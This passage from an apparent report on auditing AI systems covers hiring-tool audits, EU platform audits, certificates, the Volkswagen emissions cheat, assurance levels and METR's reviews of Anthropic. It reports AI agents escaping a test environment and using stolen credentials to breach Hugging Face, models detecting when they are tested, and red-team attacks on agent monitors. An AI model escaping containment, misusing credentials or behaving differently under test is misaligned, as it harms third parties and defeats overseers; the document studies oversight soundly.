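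DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

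Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools now. In May a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP to receive complaints and recommend action. In October the council held its first citywide hearing on AI, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy relies on enforcing existing laws. These changes give DCWP more capacity, but employers still decide whether Local Law 144 covers their tools, because the law's scope hasn't changed.

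The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the law left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors, argues for checking a firm against set criteria as well as reporting ratios, which would make the audit more like a financial audit. Wright and colleagues do credit the law with increasing the public information about some of the tools that the city's employers use.

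### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

Public bodies use AI too, and most countries already have a state auditor with the right to examine those bodies. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a review of nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies used for tasks such as assessing housing benefit, processing traffic fines and predicting where crime would occur. Some were simple sets of rules and others used machine learning. The Court had published its criteria a year earlier, so the agencies could know them before the review.

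The criteria cover five subjects. Under governance, the auditors ask what the algorithm is for, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone monitors its results. Under model and data, they ask whether it does what the agency intends and whether anyone has checked it for bias. The other subjects are privacy, ethics, and the general security of the computer systems, including who can log in and who can change the program. An auditor who asked these questions at the invented insurer would probably have discovered that a claims manager could edit the model's instructions on their own.

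Six of the nine algorithms failed at least one basic requirement. The faults included weak control over an algorithm's performance and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, hadn't checked their crime-prediction system for bias. Nine algorithms are too few to show how Dutch agencies perform in general, and a missing check for bias doesn't prove that a system is biased. Still, the Court could report a failure rate, which nobody could do in New York. It could do so because it chose the algorithms, had a legal right to the evidence, and didn't leave the agencies to decide whether they were in scope.

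A sample can also miss the worst case. The nine did not include the risk profile that DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used to choose which students to investigate for fraud. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a later audit, which found that the profile had disproportionately selected students with a non-European migration background. The paper also lists common obstacles to auditing algorithms, including restricted data, disagreement over which measure of fairness fits the case, and the lack of any requirement to publish reports.

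New York's Comptroller has begun similar reviews of government agencies. According to Government Technology, a review of four state agencies, including those responsible for prisons and driving licences, found that safeguards had fallen behind the use of AI. A more recent review criticised New York City for making some risk assessments voluntary and relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). A list compiled from such reports can have gaps, as the insurer's inventory did.

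### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These companies use AI to recommend posts, target advertisements and remove illegal content, usually with models they built themselves. Each company must pay an independent auditor every year to check that it meets all its main duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections.

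The Act regulates the auditor more tightly than Local Law 144 does. An audit firm can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its overall opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments", or "negative". A platform that receives anything less than "positive" has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The platform also has to publish the audit report.

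The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors typically found that a platform met most of its duties and failed some. One failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a minor fault in its advertising archive can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores illegal content. Readers have to go through the conclusions duty by duty, which few people outside the field will do. The auditors gave no conclusion on some duties, often the ones the public cared about most. In several cases this was because the European Commission was already investigating the same matter.

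The duties on systemic risk are the hardest to audit. The Act doesn't specify how much harm to teenagers is too much or which remedy is enough. The platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor may have little else to measure against. An auditor can confirm that the company held the meetings, wrote the assessment and adopted the measures without finding out whether fewer teenagers came to harm. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has the same reasons to be lenient as those Duflo and colleagues studied.

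*The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), by the lawyer Daphne Keller, argues that audits push platforms to turn decisions about speech into standard, countable procedures, because those are the easiest to demonstrate to an auditor. The insurer's quota shows how that could go wrong, since it is easy to audit but rewards haste.

### What the law asks of other deployers

Most new rules for deployers rely on self-assessment. The EU AI Act is the broadest. Article 26 applies to organisations that use "high-risk" systems, which include those for recruitment and for judging loan applications. These organisations must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The insurer's reviewers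 would have the authority but not the time, and an inspector would have to decide whether the duty includes giving them enough time.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, lenders that score customers, and insurers that assess risk or set prices for life and health cover. The deployer describes who could be harmed and how, what oversight it has arranged, and how people can complain. It sends the results to the regulator, but nobody independent has to check the assessment.

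These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's main list of high-risk systems.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law that would have required deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments and run a risk management programme. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the assessments. A deployer will have to tell people when it uses automated technology in an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct their data and ask for a human review.

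California's privacy regulator has issued rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. A business that processes personal data in certain risky ways must weigh the benefits against the risks and confirm to the regulator that it has done so. For processing that was already under way, the deadline is the end of 2027. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use technology in place of people to make decisions on lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare must tell those affected and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules treat a person as involved in a decision only if that person can interpret the output, actually reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Under that definition, the insurer's claims decisions would count as fully automated even though an employee clicks on each one.

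| Rule | Deployers it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers with hiring or promotion tools | Outside auditor, every year |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Outside auditor, every year |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Users of high-risk systems | The deployer |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, some lenders and insurers | The deployer, which notifies the regulator |
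| Colorado | Firms that use automated technology in important decisions | The deployer, with a human review on request |
| California, risk assessments | Firms that process personal data in risky ways | The deployer, which reports to the regulator |
| California, automated decisions | Firms that replace human judgement in listed decisions | The deployer |

California also requires some businesses to have a yearly cybersecurity audit, but the auditor can be an employee if sufficiently independent, and the audit covers data security rather than the quality of decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead required employers to disclose their use of AI and banned them from using it in ways that discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

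The invented insurer could escape several of these rules. Neither the EU's list nor California's mentions the handling of ordinary insurance claims, even though a wrongful refusal after a house fire may hurt a family more than a rejected job application. Lists of uses are easy to apply, but whoever writes them has to foresee every use that matters. Self-assessment has a different weakness. The head of claims would probably supply the information for the insurer's assessment, and might leave out the quota without meaning to deceive anyone.

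### What the certificates examine

Where the law requires no outside audit, a firm can buy a certificate to reassure its customers. The main one for organisations is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies. It covers firms that use AI as well as those that build it. To be certified, a firm needs a policy on AI, named people in charge, a procedure for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct faults. An outside certifier first reads the documents, then visits to check that the firm follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The American body that accredits certifiers began approving them for this standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the certificate.

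ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score for accuracy or fairness. A firm seeking certification identifies its own risks, decides which of the standard's controls it needs and explains any it leaves out. It can also have just one department certified. If an insurer's list of risks omits how much time reviewers get to read a file, the certifier might ask about it, but the standard sets no minimum time.

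SOC 2 is older and isn't specific to AI. An accountant reports on a firm's controls over security and, if the firm chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, as a comment filed with the California Privacy Protection Agency sets out. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An accountant doing a Type 2 examination of the insurer would have a good chance of finding the unapproved changes to the model's instructions, because security includes control over changes. KPMG expects the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, to revise the criteria to take account of technologies such as AI.

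AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose business also includes insurance for agents. It covers the agent itself, including how it protects data, resists attacks, avoids errors and stays within its permitted actions. Testers try to make the agent fail. Schellman, an assessment firm that certifies agents under AIUC-1, argues that agents need their own standard because their actions can be hard to reverse and their behaviour changes with the tools they can access.

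In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. An accountant examines the company's controls, and technical testers test the agent every quarter. SOC 2 alone could miss wrong advice from an agent whose access is well controlled, and AIUC-1 alone could miss that anyone in the firm can rewrite a sound agent's instructions.

The pairing still has gaps. In some parts of AIUC-1, such as those on harm to society, a company can meet a requirement with documents alone. The certificate is based on the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results. Most importantly, the certificate usually belongs to the company that sells the agent, not the one that uses it. The insurer could buy a certified agent from a vendor with a clean SOC 2 report and still give its reviewers four minutes per file.

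### Does a certified process lead to good outcomes?

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the pairing has a long enough record to show whether certified firms treat people better. The closest evidence comes from ISO 9001, an older certificate for quality management. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly a thousand certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. They were slightly more likely to report no injuries, but the total cost of injuries didn't clearly change. Good procedures may therefore help a business more clearly than they help the people it could harm. However, companies that seek a certificate may already be better managed, and matching them with similar firms removes only part of that difference.

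Certifiers reasonably reply that a certificate was never meant to guarantee every outcome. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, makes this argument in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article about assessments of AI developers. Desai writes that a report is useful only if its readers understand its limits as well as its conclusions, and warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. The article calls for assessors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality review, and praises the quarterly retesting in the AICPA–AIUC offering. Schellman sells these services, but the warning goes against its short-term interest.

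Another practical argument for certifying processes is that nobody could measure outcomes without logs, named owners and records of changes. The auditor who estimated the insurer's wrongful refusals needed a complete list of refused claims and the date the instructions had changed. A firm with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system would be more likely to have both.

Customers often hear stronger claims, however. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certification from Schellman "validates" that its agents operate safely. Testers can say that an agent passed certain tests on certain dates, but not how safely it works with a particular customer's data, instructions and staff.

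Certifiers could narrow this gap by adding a few measured results from the deployer's own work to each certificate. For the insurer, the most useful result would be the share of refused claims, in a random sample, that independent assessors would have paid. Producing this figure would cost more than reviewing documents, and some firms would not want to publish it. New York's experience suggests that if publication is voluntary, the firms with the worst figures will be the most likely to withhold them.

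## How can an auditor find what a firm conceals?

A firm that must pass a test to sell its product may be tempted to go further than withholding a bad result and rig the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars for almost a decade. The case is unusually well documented because the company pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted a detailed statement of facts.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

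American regulators measured a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stays still. The car followed a published schedule of speeds, so manufacturers knew in advance what a test would look like. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the US market, and its supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. According to the statement that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department, engineers working under them created software that recognised the schedule. The car used its pollution controls fully on the rollers and passed, but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

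Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the software. In November 2006 employees explained it to a head of engine development, who decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road. They later made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen during a test on rollers, so that it could recognise tests more reliably. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars through an update, which it presented to customers as an improvement.

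Outsiders began to expose the scheme when they tested the cars in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three cars while driving them on the road. They were working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

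These results, which came out in March 2014, showed that the cars polluted more on the road, but not why. A faulty part or an unusual style of driving could also have raised emissions. Volkswagen's employees offered regulators such explanations for about 18 months, and also proposed repairs. Someone who read the engine's software might have found the switch between the two modes, but would still have had to ask who ordered it and which other engines had one.

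The regulators got the answer from a Volkswagen employee. By August 2015 they were threatening to refuse approval for the 2016 models, and supervisors at the company approved a script that kept the software secret for a meeting with them in California. The employee ignored the script and told the regulators that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Employees had meanwhile begun to destroy evidence, and about 40 people at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

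While regulators were questioning Volkswagen about its smaller engine, they accepted its word about a larger one. In March 2015 Audi employees told the California regulator that the 3-litre diesel didn't have the same problem, and the regulator approved the new model for sale the next day. That engine had cheating software too, and its emissions were up to nine times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's timeline, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

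### Is the model or the firm behaving differently?

AI models increasingly show signs of detecting when someone is testing them, as OpenAI reported in November 2026 in the system card (a safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra. Volkswagen's cars changed their behaviour under test because people had decided that they should, but a model can pick up on clues that a situation is artificial without anyone at the developer or the insurer having intended it. A firm can also mislead an auditor when its model behaves consistently, by providing the wrong model, altered records or employees who have rehearsed their answers.

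Suppose the insurer's auditor tests a copy of the claims system on invented claims and finds 5 per cent of its recommendations wrong, but finds 9 per cent wrong in a random sample of last month's real claims. The test result may be lower because the model detected that it was being tested, because the claims department supplied a copy without the strict instruction on missing receipts, or because the invented claims were easier.

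The auditor can narrow this down by rerunning last month's real claims through the copy, with the same text, instructions and dates. A model receives only its input, so it can't distinguish an exact replay from the original. If the recommendations differ by more than the model's normal randomness, the copy isn't the system that handled those claims, and the insurer has to explain why. Configuration drift is one possible reason. If the recommendations match, the insurer supplied the right system, and the auditor should look for whatever made the invented claims different. The auditor could start by rewriting them to resemble real files, with the usual spelling mistakes and bad scans.

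The replay is reliable only if the record of the original input is accurate. If the claims department can edit that record, the auditor needs a copy from someone else. Making test claims more realistic helps when the model can distinguish tests from real claims, but not when the claims department is dishonest.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rank audits of AI developers by how much each audit depends on the developer's honesty. They call the ranks AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each higher level gives the auditor more access.

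At AAL-1, limited assurance, the auditor examines one system. The developer lets the auditor question several versions of the model and switch safety filters on and off. It also provides an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about its practices, which the auditor largely takes on trust. This audit can uncover dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and glaring contradictions between a firm's policies and its other documents. It can't detect deliberate concealment or differences between the documents and the actual work. At the insurer, the auditor would try out some claims, read the rule that a person must review each decision, and hear from the head of claims that everyone follows it.

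AAL-2, moderate assurance, relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. The auditor reads records of decisions and past incidents, interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use. This is enough to expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas the auditor samples, but the auditor still assumes that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively lying. The hypothetical audit of the insurer was roughly at this level. It found the unapproved changes to the instructions because the log recorded them and nobody had tampered with it. If a manager had also been able to change the instructions without the log recording it, the auditor might well have missed this.

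At AAL-3 (high assurance), the auditor stays for several years, can study the inner workings of every model and may examine any decision. Automated monitoring runs throughout, the auditor can read internal messages about safety, and someone other than the auditee pays for the audit. Such an audit should catch most concealment, including large training runs that the developer hasn't disclosed. It could still fail if the monitoring were compromised or several parties colluded. At the insurer, the auditor would see each change to the instructions as it happened, the time reviewers spent on files, and managers' messages about targets. Auditors could probably reach something like AAL-3 for the insurer's staff and records sooner than for a developer, because the insurer has so little computing hardware to account for. They would still need the developer's help to inspect the model.

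AAL-4, very high assurance, should detect cheating even by a determined company with ample resources. Several independent teams inspect the computing hardware, use logs that reveal any tampering, and arrive without warning. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. The cheating it still could not detect would mainly rely on methods that nobody has thought of or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. An insurer has no secret training runs for auditors to find, so most of these measures would be wasted on it, but unannounced visits would be useful even in a much cheaper audit.

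The paper gives these rough estimates for developers, and describes the costs as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
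| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. Neither level is designed to catch a company that lies skilfully. But an insurer's auditor doesn't have to wait for the higher levels, because some useful evidence comes from sources that managers control less or not at all.

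### Evidence from outside management's control

An unannounced visit lets auditors see how people work on an ordinary day, so it exposes habits very well but often misses rare events. If the insurer's reviewers approve claims unread every day, one visit should be enough. If they do it only on the last working day of each month, about one day in 20, ten visits on random days would have a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of missing it.

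Visits cost money, disrupt work and bring outsiders into a room where private medical letters are handled. But two auditors can spend a morning in a claims department for a tiny fraction of the cost of an AAL-1 audit, and they only need to see how long each file stays open, not what it contains. A more serious weakness is that a manager can suspend the quota as soon as the auditors arrive, so the auditors should compare that morning's pace with the system's time records for the previous week.

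An auditor can ask a regulator or ombudsman, as well as the insurer, for complaints from people the firm may have harmed. The files are private, but the regulator can remove names before handing them over. Some complainants will be mistaken or opportunistic, so the auditor can look for clusters, such as many complaints about missing receipts since May, and then re-decide a sample of the claims.

An auditor can check the insurer's records against the developer's. If the insurer reports that it used the model on 100,000 claims and the developer billed it for 160,000 requests, the auditor has to find out what the other 60,000 were. They may be harmless repeats or come from a system missing from the inventory. The developer may also be able to show which version of the model answered each request and what instructions came with it, which the auditor needs to replay the requests accurately.

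Both companies may object that these logs contain customers' data and trade secrets, but the auditor often doesn't need to read the contents. Dates, version labels and a fingerprint of the instructions (a short code that changes whenever the text does) would reveal an unrecorded edit. For material the auditor must read in full, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want the auditor to count a refusal of access without good reason against the company, as financial auditors may already do.

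A supplier's records are an independent check on a firm only if the supplier is independent of that firm. When Volkswagen employees were deleting documents, some asked an engineering company in Berlin to delete its copies too. Volkswagen owned half of the company and was its largest customer. A large AI developer has thousands of customers, so it has little reason to protect one insurer, although it may want to hide its own faults.

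Employees usually know the most about what a firm conceals. An auditor who interviews the insurer's reviewers should choose them from the payroll, without help from the head of claims, and speak to each one alone. Former employees are worth finding too, since the insurer no longer controls their pay. After pleading guilty, Volkswagen had to give an independent monitor access to its staff and use its best efforts to arrange access to former employees and suppliers. Employees may give away confidential information, so the auditor should agree in advance how to handle customers' data. They may also use an interview to settle scores with a manager, a risk the auditor can limit by checking each important statement against records or another witness.

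A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing without being asked. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for such reports and, at AAL-4, payments for disclosing theft or unexplained use of computing power. Payments may attract false accusations, so an auditor should investigate a report and let the accused person respond before publishing anything. The auditor could also withhold payment until other evidence confirms the report.

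The Volkswagen case suggests that auditors can't count on whistleblowers. Engineers had objected internally since 2006, but the employee who departed from the company's account did so nine years later, when regulators already had road measurements that Volkswagen couldn't explain. That evidence may have made it easier to speak, so auditors are likely to learn more from interviews if they bring outside evidence with them.

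### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even employees who want to help an auditor may fear losing their jobs. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it.

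OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

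Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in posts online and in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the three write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the work. Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The three maintain that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and believed that senior colleagues supported the work.

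By contrast, Wang says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she once opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI published no evidence for its accusation, and the researchers benefit from the explanation that makes them look better. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator. Only Korbak reported being told that contact with METR was the reason, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for talking to evaluators.

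The case is stronger evidence that unclear rules can discourage people from talking. Korbak and colleagues write that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak, though this is their impression and not the result of a staff survey. But anyone still at OpenAI could see that the company had dismissed METR's main technical contact without publicly explaining which action crossed the line. A cautious person would probably tell the next evaluator less, even if the dismissal was justified. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Later in October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the company to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

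The letter also says that OpenAI was more open before the dismissals and encouraged employees to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. Staff can therefore work closely with an evaluator when their employer wants them to, but an auditor has to plan for the employer changing its mind.

Before the first interview, the auditor and the insurer's board could agree in writing on what reviewers may discuss and how they should pass on claim files. The insurer would promise not to punish anyone for a truthful answer given within those rules. Six months after the interviews, the auditor could ask which interviewees had left or moved to a worse job, and contact them directly to ask why. The insurer could still dismiss someone for a real offence, but it would have to show the auditor its evidence.

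## What have the first audits of AI companies examined?

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, began by giving models sets of tasks, often shortly before release, and measuring what they could do without help. In January 2025 it argued that such tests aren't enough, because a model can be dangerous inside the company before anyone outside can use it. METR still tests models, but its list of publications shows that between October 2025 and November 2026 it also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times, and its staff twice attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents.

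### Checking a company's argument

In a risk report, a developer explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The claim covered the use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 by both Anthropic and its customers. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the complete draft, a version with confidential passages removed, and other material. METR accepted the risk estimate but questioned some of the reasoning. It also acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

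This resembles a financial audit more than a benchmark does, because the company makes a claim and an outsider examines whether the evidence supports it. A true claim can still rest on poor evidence, as METR found with Anthropic's next general risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR had previously found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

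METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Similarly, American audit inspectors can call an audit deficient even though the company's accounts may be right. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first. Readers could therefore see what the company had written before an outsider objected.

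Two exercises tested an internal control by looking for ways past companies' monitoring systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research.

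### How much does AI speed up Anthropic's research?

The most ambitious of these examinations is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assesses how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's work on better AI. If each model helps build the next one, dangerous abilities may arrive faster than safeguards or regulators can adapt.

METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied test scores for released and unreleased models, as well as data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI within the company. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast,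 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks and rises more steeply when progress is faster. The result depended on how METR analysed the index.

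| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

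The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range is the better guide. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. Much of a researcher's work, unlike a well-specified task, has no answer that someone can check.

To attribute the increase to AI, METR had to consider what else had changed. It was confident that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 per cent figure is right, the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, then without AI the company would be working at about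 1.2 times its old pace.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole might be moving only twice as fast, so it would be an abstraction error to treat them as a measure of the company's speed. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 55 of them twelvefold. Those 55 hours shrink to under five, but the other 45, which might be spent waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next, stay the same. The project then takes about half as long as before. These figures are only an illustration, and METR did not derive its estimate this way.

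For the same reason, the estimate is a finding about an organisation rather than a model. Anthropic is the deployer here, since the question is what happened when its researchers used its own models. The same model would speed up another laboratory by a different amount if that laboratory had fewer chips, less skilled staff or slower decisions. METR could do the work from the company's records, such as the date on which most employees got access to each unreleased model, without using the models themselves. It had no second Anthropic without AI for comparison, so it had to compare the company with its own past, as an auditor of the invented insurer would.

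### The August report and the missing evidence

METR also used its access to check Anthropic's public claims. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of the speed-up factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

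Whether a company has crossed a threshold matters because its safety policy may then require new precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by that time. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused Anthropic to change its position.

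An outsider with only the public report could not have found the discrepancy, and outsiders can't check most of METR's own work either. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

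That reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to rivals and could add to the danger that METR was studying. It is also convenient for the company. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell careful evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion. The November assessment falls well short of that standard. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's judgement without making the evidence public.

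### Does a company keep its own rules?

METR mostly tested claims about risk. Auditors could also check whether a company does what it has promised. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers they will test for and the precautions they will take at each level of risk. That month, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that outsiders review whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews.

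The proposal covers only whether a company complies with its framework. The researchers leave the question of whether the framework is good enough to what they call an adequacy review. A company that promises very little can therefore pass a compliance review, and its customers may not realise that passing doesn't mean the framework is adequate.

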